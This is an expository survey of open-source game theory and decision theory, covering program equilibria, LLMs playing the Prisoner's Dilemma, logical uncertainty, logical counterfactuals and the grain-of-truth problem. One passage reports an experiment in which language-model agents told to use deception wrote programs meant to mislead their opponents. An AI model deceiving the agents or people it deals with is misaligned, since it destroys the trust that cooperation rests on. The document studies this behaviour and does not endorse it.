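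If the number measures conduct directly, players can be more relaxed. Suppose it gives the probability *m* that the opponent will make the same move as the player. A cooperator then expects 3*m*, and a defector expects 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 5 − 4*m*. Cooperation is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. (This is evidential reasoning again.)

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) scored how similar language models' responses were on several benchmarks, then had the models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game, each model saw only the similarity score. Most scores were between 62 and 99 per cent. When the models judged similarity themselves, they most commonly earned about 55 to 73 per cent of the best possible total payoff, with extremes of 40 and 80 per cent.

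So the models did respond to the number, but it is less clear whether they should, because two models can give the same answers on a benchmark and make different moves in a game. A designer could train a model to answer the benchmark like its opponent and still defect, and this deviation would be undetectable. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people made a similar mistake by being more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

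### Parameters instead of programs

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and small changes to the numbers usually cause small changes in behaviour. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a version of the program game that works this way. Each player chooses parameters instead of a program, and a continuous function turns both players' parameters into probabilities of each action. In their simplest model, each player *i* chooses one number θᵢ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

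pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and θⱼ is the opponent's number. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, neither responds at all.

The players learn by selfish gradient ascent, which means that each repeatedly nudges its own parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both start at 0, so each cooperates half the time. If Row raises its parameter slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises by some small amount δ and Column's rises by γδ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row loses 1.5δ by cooperating more and gains 3.5γδ because Column does. The change pays if γ is above 1.5/3.5, or 3/7. For mutual cooperation worth R, mutual defection worth P, and T and S for the defector and the cooperator when only one defects, the general formula is

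γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

In simulations of four games, including a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 5/7, learning switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted value.

This threshold describes only the direction in which learning starts. Todorov and colleagues also check whether the end point is an equilibrium, by fixing one player at 5 and trying every value for the other. Neither player gains by moving away from full cooperation when the coupling is 1.5, but a player can gain when it is 0.7, which is still well above 3/7. A player who drops to about −4.7 cooperates only 23 per cent of the time, but the opponent reacts too weakly to punish this and still cooperates 85 per cent of the time, so the player's payoff rises from 3 to nearly 4.

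In this model the players can't choose how strongly they react, because the coupling is part of the rules. Todorov and colleagues relax this by letting a small neural network determine the response and training it together with the players' parameters. If the network starts with a strong enough response to the opponent, both players learn to cooperate. If it starts with none, they don't reliably find cooperation, even though the network could represent it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports a similar difficulty in its own experiments and in earlier work by Hutter on grounded programs. When each player repeatedly switches to the best response, learning fails to reach the cooperative equilibria that exist.

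### Language models as authors and readers

Language models can read and write programs, so they can play program games without a theorist to design their entries. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models read programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and then ran the programs to check the answers.

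The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2 per cent after Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it can't have relied mainly on labels such as "tit for tat". Asking a model to reason step by step helped a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Programs that randomise were harder for the models to classify.

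These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well read code better. But the test leaves out the difficult part of open-source games, which is predicting what two programs will do when each one's behaviour depends on the other's. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't read the other program's code, so the model never faces this problem.

In a further experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, the two agents wrote new programs, which then played ten rounds of a base game, either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. While running, a program could read its opponent's current code, but the agent writing it could see only the opponent's code from the previous stage. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is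 the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, and GPT-4o classified the tactics in each program. All three types got their highest payoffs against the agents that avoided deception, but exploited them only moderately. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code to mislead their opponents, and this gave them little advantage over those opponents.

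The agents' programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat that respond to the opponent's past moves. The agents kept adapting to the opponent's code, but mostly by reading it between stages rather than by writing programs that read it. GPT-4o judged only 9.9 per cent of the later programs to be independent of what the opponent had submitted before.

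It is hard to credit the cooperation to open source code, because the base game was repeated and repetition alone can sustain cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations of the three types. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma both the non-deceptive and the deceptive type could be stable. They call such results approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions for one model, and some other program might do better. They also note that the models' training data probably included writing about these strategies.

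### Private information about payoffs

Reading a program may not reveal what its owner knows. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. A weak country 2 then accepts any share of at least 0.1, and a strong one accepts only 0.6 or more. If country 1 thinks country 2 has a 20 per cent chance of being strong, it gets 0.76 on average by offering 0.1 and only 0.4 by offering 0.6. It therefore offers 0.1, and if country 2 is strong, they go to war, although both would have preferred a settlement.

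Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength. Economists have shown that under many conditions such disclosure solves the problem, because players with good news reveal it and others can then infer that those who stay silent have bad news. But in this example the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences, which country 1 could attack. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection and fights.

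Country 2 needs a way to reveal its information only to a country that has committed itself not to take advantage. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device that determines how to act and whom to share information with, depending on the other players' devices. If all the devices match the agreed ones, the players reveal their information to each other and carry out the agreement. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that player.

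The result is another folk theorem. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and give every player, whatever their private information, at least the payoff they could expect if the others punished them without revealing their own private information. Secrecy matters because a player who knew the punishers' information might be able to avoid some of the punishment. In the contracts of Peters and Szentes, players reveal their information unconditionally, so punishers cannot keep theirs hidden and fewer outcomes can be supported in equilibrium.

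An earlier theorem by Forges, for players who can't prove what they know, also requires that no player can gain by lying about their private information. In some bargaining problems, this rules out every efficient outcome. Verified disclosure removes the requirement, since nobody can lie.

The devices in the theorem recognise each other by identity, so they have CliqueBot's weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build programs that extend Oesterheld's grounded program. These programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

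### Players who expect different agreements

Players who expect different agreements can end up punishing each other. In the earlier example, Row's program accepts only 3 each and Column's accepts only 4 for Column, so both players earn 1.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose a way to limit the damage in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each player submits a default program together with a *renegotiation function*, which takes an outcome and returns either the same outcome or a *Pareto improvement*, meaning one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The combined program works as follows:

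1. It determines what would happen if all the players' default programs played each other.
2. It applies each player's renegotiation function to that outcome.
3. If all the functions return the same improvement, it plays its part in it.
4. Otherwise it does what its default program would have done.

In the example, suppose both players attach a function that replaces mutual defection with mutual cooperation and leaves every other outcome alone. The default programs still conflict, but each player now earns 3 instead of 1. Neither has to accept the other's proposal in advance. The improvement is *safe* in the sense that, whatever the default programs do, neither player ends up worse off than they would have been without the function.

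The players still have to coordinate on an improvement, because the default outcome stands if their functions return different ones. Renegotiation can also encourage Column to demand more. Without it, Column risks falling to 1 by demanding 4, but with it, Column gets 4 if Row gives in and 3 if not, so Column loses nothing by demanding more. If Row expects Column's default program to be the same either way, adding a renegotiation function can't hurt. But if Row expects Column to become greedier on seeing the function, Row may prefer to leave it out. The right choice depends on what Row expects of Column, which theorems about equilibria don't determine.

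### Where the beliefs come from

A program such as CliqueBot or DupocBot doesn't need a prior over opponents when it can read its opponent's full source code, because it can check that code directly. When several possible opponents look the same to the program, it needs a prior to weigh them.

Suppose a program can see only that its opponent searches for proofs. The opponent might be DupocBot, or it might be a program that searches for proofs and then defects regardless of what it finds. Both fit what the program sees equally well, so their relative probability comes entirely from the prior. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if the prior makes DupocBot nine times as likely as the other opponent, and defects if the prior makes them equally likely.

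The opponent, in turn, needs to know this program's prior as well as its rule to predict what it will do, because the same rule leads to cooperation with one prior and defection with another. The models in this area mostly deal with this by assumption. Duclaux and colleagues assign each program its belief through a fixed map. They also treat all eight programs as equally likely when they measure transparency, and they admit that this assumption may be wrong if some programs are more common. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that all players share one prior about each other's private information. Without a shared prior, players need beliefs about each other's beliefs as well as about each other's code.

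## What an agent must believe about a program it has read

CliqueBot and FairBot need no prior, but their designers built them for one game. FairBot's code refers to cooperating and defecting and contains no payoffs. If a new table paid both players 4 for mutual defection, two FairBots would still cooperate for 3 each until somebody rewrote them. A general agent receives the table along with the opponent's code, and has to derive its action from what it believes. For each action *a* it needs to compute

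V(*a*) = P(C | *a*) · u(*a*, C) + P(D | *a*) · u(*a*, D),

where P(C | *a*) is the probability that the opponent cooperates, supposing that the agent plays *a*. It then takes the action with the highest value.

The agent can take the payoffs from the table, but it must infer the probabilities from the code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards without a model of the world, treats an agent's way of choosing as separate from its environment. An opponent that has read the agent's code is part of the environment, so that separation fails.

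### Known code, unknown output

An agent that has read a program may still not know what it will do. Suppose a program called Judge could take the text of any program and any input, always halt, and correctly report whether the program cooperates on that input. A designer could then write a program that runs Judge on its own text and input and does the opposite of what Judge reports. Judge would be wrong about this program, so Judge can't exist. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give Alan Turing's halting problem as the classic example of a question about programs that no program can answer in every case.

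If the opponent's program is certain to halt, the agent can in principle run it to find out what it will do, but the run may take longer than the agent has.

Many individual programs can still be analysed. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives the example of Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, for software that finds and repairs security flaws. Mayhem builds a formal model of a program and traces possible paths from input to output, without needing the source code. However, the programs it analysed were not built to predict Mayhem.

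### Uncertainty about logical facts

Suppose an opponent's whole program is to cooperate if the 87,653rd digit of π is even and defect if it is odd. An agent that has read this program knows everything relevant about the opponent, but it must compute the digit to know what the opponent will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the same digit to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin toss is *empirical*, and only an observation can remove it. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical*, because the answer follows from what the agent already knows and the agent can find it by thinking.

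A sensible agent with no time to compute the digit would give each of its opponent's actions probability ½. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting 3. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow these probabilities, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, the axioms of arithmetic prove it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is odd, a perfect Bayesian must give "even" probability 0.

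Demski and Garrabrant explain what goes wrong when an agent starts with intermediate probabilities for mathematical statements and updates on each new proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that a rich enough theory implies. Such a prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities can swing back and forth forever as proofs arrive. Updating on ordinary evidence is also a problem, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. "The opponent runs this code" is a definite hypothesis, but an agent that can't work out what the code does can't tell how probable that hypothesis made any observation.

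Garrabrant and colleagues replace full consistency with a weaker requirement. They treat the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and imagine traders buying and selling at these prices while a slow process proves theorems. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices never let any efficiently computable trading strategy make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a simple pattern, some trader could exploit the error repeatedly, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

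"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program whose running time grows with its input. The program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor still comes to expect that the output for each new input will be 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could finish the run. It also learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a far-off digit of π is 7, if the digits are hard to predict. Similarly, after working out the behaviour of many opponents in a family, a logical inductor could form a good estimate of how the next one behaves without running it.

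Logical induction helps less with one unfamiliar opponent, because its theorems concern infinite sequences of statements and set no limit on how long the inductor takes to learn a given pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and add that it doesn't make decisions. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Foundations of rational agency* lists logical uncertainty as a problem that open-source game theory may have to solve, because what an opponent's code outputs is a logical fact. It also cites later work that found flaws in logical induction as a basis for decisions.

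### Supposing one's own action

The π program ignores its input, so the agent only has to estimate a digit. Against an opponent that responds to the agent's code, the agent has to ask what the opponent would do if that code output *a*. But the code outputs only one action, so for every other action the agent has to suppose something false about a program that both players can read.

The standard definition of conditional probability fails here. It sets P(C | *a*) equal to the probability of C and *a* together, divided by the probability of *a*. If the agent is certain that it won't play *a*, this is 0/0. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the value is defined but not necessarily sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if a cosmic ray disturbs its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent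 is damaged and should pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad.

The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant object, using the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might still get the job if its code made it steal rarely and at random, but not if its code made it steal habitually. The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the opponent cooperates with any program that cooperates at least 95 per cent of the time. An agent that defects at random in 1 per cent of its games earns 5 in those games and 3 in the others. Defection therefore looks better in its records, but if the agent changes its code to defect every time, the opponent defects too and the agent earns 1.

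Two stories from Soares and Fallenstein show more precisely what a good supposition must do. In both, an honest researcher has read an investing agent's source code and can predict the agent's behavior perfectly.

- The agent faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher knows whether the scandal is real, and asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent knows this rule. When the request arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays. Agents that pay lose about $100.2 million on average, and agents that refuse lose $0.6 million.
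- The researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if the agent is going to pay. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner treats the release as settled and pays. An agent that was going to refuse would never have faced the demand.

The researcher's prediction depends on the agent's code and the scandal doesn't, so supposing a different action should change the prediction but not the scandal. The evidential reasoner lets the scandal change, and the causal reasoner holds the prediction fixed. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want the agent to suppose a different output of its *algorithm*, wherever anybody runs or predicts that algorithm, and to choose a whole policy for responding to observations instead of a single action.

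Nobody has made this precise. To apply it, an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent's code, even if the opponent's designer wrote it in another programming language or disguised it. The agent would also have to handle opponents that are not exact copies, such as one that may do what the agent does 80 per cent of the time, rely on a rough model of the agent, or resemble the agent without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no satisfactory theory of these *logical counterfactuals* exists.

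### The five-and-ten problem

Logical proof seems to offer a way out, since an agent can prove statements of the form "if I do this, that follows" and act on them. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can fail even when there is no opponent. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It has its own source code and that of its environment, which simply pays whatever the agent takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

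"if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*".

If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With a long enough search, this agent always takes the $5.

The reason is Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
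2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half has a false antecedent, and in logic a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable. The agent's proof system can establish this from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid and the agent never believes anything false, so more thinking doesn't help. Taking the $10 would have paid $10, but the agent's conditional doesn't describe what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

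The agent described here treats the two actions differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof comparing the two actions, starting with the shortest. In this simple environment it finds the obvious proof and takes the $10. But if the environment computes the same result in a more complicated way, the misleading proof can be shorter, and the agent then takes the $5. Making the agent uncertain about its situation often doesn't prevent this mistake. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can still make it when reasoning about that possibility.

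Critch and colleagues' DIMCID has the same problem, because it defects when it finds its proof, which makes the antecedent "if I cooperate" false. CIMCIC avoids this because it cooperates when it finds its proof, which makes the antecedent true. If a proof relied on CIMCIC not cooperating, finding that proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, contradicting the proof.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a general agent with the same protection. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a policy that provably leads to each one, and adopts the first policy it finds. If it relied on a proof that it would not adopt some policy, it would adopt that policy and make the proof's conclusion false, which can't happen if its proof system is sound.

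The protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Suppose a program always outputs "Low" in a game where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The same procedure, applied to this program from outside, can name Medium as the program's best choice, because anything follows from the false supposition that the program outputs Medium. The agent also needs to know whether a proof exists, which no program can determine in general, and it can't act on outcomes that are merely likely. There may be no proofs to find if the opponent is also searching for proofs about the agent.

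### Loops and logical time

In ordinary game theory, two decisions can stand in three relations: neither player knows the other's choice, the first knows the second's, or the second knows the first's. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* adds a fourth for open-source games, a loop, in which each choice depends on information about the other. A loop goes further than a Nash equilibrium, where a player who learned the opponent's action would have no reason to change their own. The player's program in a loop has that information, or tries to get it, before it acts.

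Some loops have no consistent solution. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. If it could prove that its own copy cooperates, both would defect, so no such proof exists and both cooperate. Other loops have more than one solution. When two programs each copy the move they predict from the other, "both cooperate" and "both defect" are equally accurate predictions. Two FairBots both cooperate, while two CupodBots both defect.

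An agent therefore can't always ask a neutral forecaster what will happen and then decide how to act. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* concludes that goals and beliefs can't be cleanly separated here, and proposes giving the forecaster a list of outcomes ranked by preference. But two agents with different lists may look for different solutions, which brings back the problem of selecting an equilibrium.

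Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) suggests thinking about these loops in terms of *logical time*. A chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that the game would end in defeat, and makes another move. The real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game comes earlier in logical time, even though it never takes place. An agent can predict an opponent by examining similar games small enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. It can treat these as earlier rounds and play tit for tat in a game that happens only once. Oesterheld's grounded program does something like this when it copies a simulated move.

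Coming later, in the sense of basing your choice on a prediction of the other player's, can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Slepnev in which a human and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both receive nothing. The human writes 9, trusting the machine to predict it. The machine does, and its best reply is 1. Both write at the same moment, but the machine's choice depends on the human's, so the machine gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the machine is the better predictor.

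Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to formalise it as it stands. It also has the folk theorem's problem of allowing many equilibria. Two agents that both treat a single game as one round of a series may imagine different series, so one may regard a move as a first offence while the other regards it as retaliation.

### Learning what code means

Every agent so far has understood the language its opponent's program is written in. In 2024 Kosoy posed a harder problem without this assumption. An agent plays many opponents in turn, one game with each. Each player can see the other's code, but the agent has to learn from experience what code means. Kosoy had only vague ideas about how to solve this, though she believed a solution exists.

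Tit for tat is useless here because the agent never plays the same opponent twice. The agent can instead use what it learned in earlier games about how a program's text relates to its actions. Similarity between texts is a poor guide, since changing one symbol can reverse what a program does. The agent needs to learn rules for how the parts of a program combine to determine what it does.

Suppose that many opponents' programs consist of one unknown word, which may mean "do what the other program does" or "always cooperate". If the agent has cooperated in every game so far, both meanings predict what it has seen, but they imply different payoffs for defecting. If the agent gives "do what the other program does" probability *w*, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth *w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 − 4*w*. The agent should cooperate if *w* is above ½, and as long as it keeps cooperating, *w*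 stays at its prior value. A single defection would show which meaning is right. It would be much less informative if the word might also mean "cooperate with programs that usually cooperate", because it could then mislead the agent as it misleads the would-be security guard.

Kosoy conjectures more broadly that a learning algorithm can acquire deduction itself. The designer of such an agent wouldn't need to choose a system of axioms, the way FairBot's designer chose Peano Arithmetic, because the agent could learn which axioms are useful.

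### Four demands on a prior

None of these works sets out a list of what a code-reading agent's prior must provide, but together they imply four demands:

1. **It must link program text to behaviour.** If the prior treats every new text as unrelated to earlier ones, the agent learns nothing from one opponent about the next, and seeing the code is no help.
2. **It must cover computations that the agent has not run.** The agent needs probabilities between 0 and 1 for what known code will output, and they should respect relations it can already see, for example that one program can't both cooperate and defect in the same game.
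3. **It must include opponents who model the agent.** A Bayesian can never raise a weight of zero, so an agent that leaves out such opponents can't learn that it has met one. Including them is difficult when the opponent reasons as well as the agent does, the case that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* takes up.
4. **It must support suppositions about the agent's own output.** These have to cover actions the agent won't take, and they should change whatever depends on its code and nothing else. Infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses can leave part of the opponent's behaviour open, offers one approach.

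Meeting all four at once is hard. If the prior includes opponents who model the agent, the agent's own code appears inside its hypotheses. An agent that is good at estimating what code will do without running it can then estimate what it will do itself. As it becomes certain of its own action, the conditional probabilities for its other actions approach 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant note that an ideal Bayesian who knows its own source code has this problem from the start, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what it will do. A designer could protect the agent's suppositions about its other actions by making it worse at predicting its own code, but that would also make it worse at predicting opponents with similar code.

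## Whether a prior can contain an opponent who models you back

The requirement that a prior include opponents who model the agent can be stated exactly in the theory of repeated games. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and each sees the other's past actions but not the program or plan behind them. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a prior over the opponent's strategies, updates it after every round, and maximises expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. The prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

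This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the opponent is also a Bayesian whose strategy depends on its own prior about the first player. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a rich class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

### What a grain of truth achieves

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that if Bayesian players satisfy this condition, their forecasts of future play become accurate with probability 1. The players must know their own payoffs and see every action, but they don't need to know each other's payoffs. For any ε > 0, play from some time on also closely resembles an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

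A short calculation shows why a tiny weight is enough. Let *w* be the prior weight on the true strategy, μ(*h*) the true probability of a sequence of opponent's moves *h*, and ξ(*h*) the probability that the player's whole prior gives to that sequence. Since the true strategy is one of the hypotheses,

ξ(*h*) ≥ *w* · μ(*h*).

Suppose *w* is 1/1000 and the opponent never randomises, so the true sequence has μ(*h*) = 1. The product of the probabilities the player assigns to the moves that occur then never falls below 1/1000. Each time the player assigns the actual move a probability of ½ or less, the product falls by at least half. That can happen at most nine times in the whole game, because ten halvings would bring the product to 1/1024 or less.

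Once both players forecast accurately and respond optimally to their forecasts, they are close to equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires slightly less than a grain of truth. Each player's beliefs need only give positive probability to whatever can happen under the real strategies.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a small class of strategies contains a patient player's best response to any opponent in the class. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or the opponent's first defection, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class includes the strategy with no set round, which defects only after the opponent does. A patient player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 11 does best to start in round 10, and that plan is also in the class. Two patient Bayesian players with priors over this class end up either cooperating forever or both defecting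 from some round onwards, depending on those priors.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit for tat is added to this class, the class no longer always contains a player's best response. After a round of mutual defection, for example, a patient player who is fairly sure of facing tit for tat should cooperate once to restart cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

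### Why the best response escapes

The difficulty is easiest to see in *matching pennies*. Each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the two coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses heads with probability ½.

Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and at first considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* rounds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for heads in the next round. If the mismatcher has shown six heads in ten rounds, the matcher forecasts heads with probability 7/12 and therefore shows heads for certain. The mismatcher reasons in the same way, so whenever either player's forecast differs from ½, that player picks one side for certain, and the side changes as the counts change.

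Neither player therefore uses a fixed probability, although each is sure that the other does. Each player's prior covers every fixed probability but gives no weight to the strategy the other actually uses. Adding "respond to the counts so far" to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to an opponent who does that is another strategy, which anticipates the response. That strategy has to be added too, and so on.

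### Two impossibility results

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the difficulty is widespread. In many infinitely repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a sense he calls neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise this result and a later one by Nachbar as a conflict between four properties of a class of strategies:

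- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as exchanging the names of two actions, give another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every strategy in the class that randomises, there is one that doesn't, and it takes only actions that the first takes with more than some minimum probability.
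- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows how they collide. To keep the argument short, suppose the matcher's best response *s* never randomises.

1. Exchange heads and tails in *s*. The result is a strategy that always shows the opposite of what *s* shows. By symmetry it is in the class, so the mismatcher might use it.
2. By learnability, the matcher would come to predict this opponent, and could then win every round by matching.
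3. But *s* loses every round against this opponent, so *s* can't be a best response.

Purity extends the argument to strategies that do randomise.

Nachbar's result covers only games in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, so it doesn't apply to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection dominates in each round. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that its learnability condition is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn the strategies that an optimising opponent would use. He finds that, under this weaker condition, Bayesian learning is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, where the players want to match each other's choices.

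Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that the players don't know each other's payoffs. They make no assumption about the players' priors and don't even assume that the players are Bayesian. In their example, the prizes in matching pennies are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

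Suppose first that both players care only about the current round. B has alternated between heads and tails, so A predicts tails next and plays tails for certain. If B predicts A well, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. If both players predict accurately, they can't both choose a side for certain, so at least one of them has to randomise. A rational player randomises only when both actions are exactly equally good. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, B randomises only if B's tastes make the two actions exactly equal at that probability. Only finitely many forecasts are possible at any point in the game, so if B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they fit any of these forecasts exactly is zero.

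The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, which needs a much longer proof. Its main assumptions are these:

- The base game has two players with exactly opposed interests, and every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.
- Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount from a continuous distribution. The players know the distribution, but each learns only their own payoffs.
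- Both players are perfectly rational and learn only from the actions they see.

If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the opponent, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. An outside observer could miss this failure. In matching pennies, for example, players who respond to the frequencies of each other's past moves choose heads and tails in proportions that approach the equilibrium, although neither ever learns to predict the other's next move.

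A program's text may contain its payoffs, so reading it could give a player information that Foster and Young exclude. But a player who knows the payoffs still has to predict an opponent whose action depends on a prediction of that player.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs access to an idealised device, a *reflective oracle*. Take a program T that can toss fair coins and consult the oracle, an input *x*, and a fraction *p* between 0 and 1. The query (T, *x*, *p*) asks whether T outputs 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may choose its answer at random. Let P(T(*x*) = 1) be the probability that T outputs 1 when it runs with this oracle. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

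- P(T(*x*) = 1) > *p* implies that it returns 1, and
- P(T(*x*) = 0) > 1 − *p* implies that it returns 0.

For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the second condition applies exactly when the probability of a 1 is below *p*. If that probability equals *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return either answer with any probability. The same can happen with programs that sometimes run forever.

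This freedom avoids the contradiction that ruled out Judge, the program that was supposed to predict every other program. A designer can again write a contrary program, T, which queries the oracle about T with *p* = ½ and outputs the opposite bit. If the oracle returns 1 to this query with probability *q*, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

1. Suppose *q* is less than ½. Then T outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, so the oracle must return 1 every time. That makes *q* equal to 1, a contradiction.
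2. Suppose *q* is greater than ½. Then T outputs 0 with probability greater than ½, so the oracle must return 0 every time. That makes *q* equal to 0, a contradiction.
3. Suppose *q* is ½. Then T outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so neither condition applies, and answering at random is allowed.

The only consistent solution, or *fixed point*, is for the oracle to toss a fair coin. Judge could not do this because it had to give one definite answer.

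The same reasoning turns the regress in matching pennies into an equilibrium. Suppose the matcher's program queries whether the mismatcher's program shows heads with probability greater than ½, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The mismatcher's program makes the same query about the matcher's, but shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the mismatcher favoured heads, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if the mismatcher favours tails, or if the matcher favours either side. Both programs must therefore show heads with probability ½, which is the Nash equilibrium.

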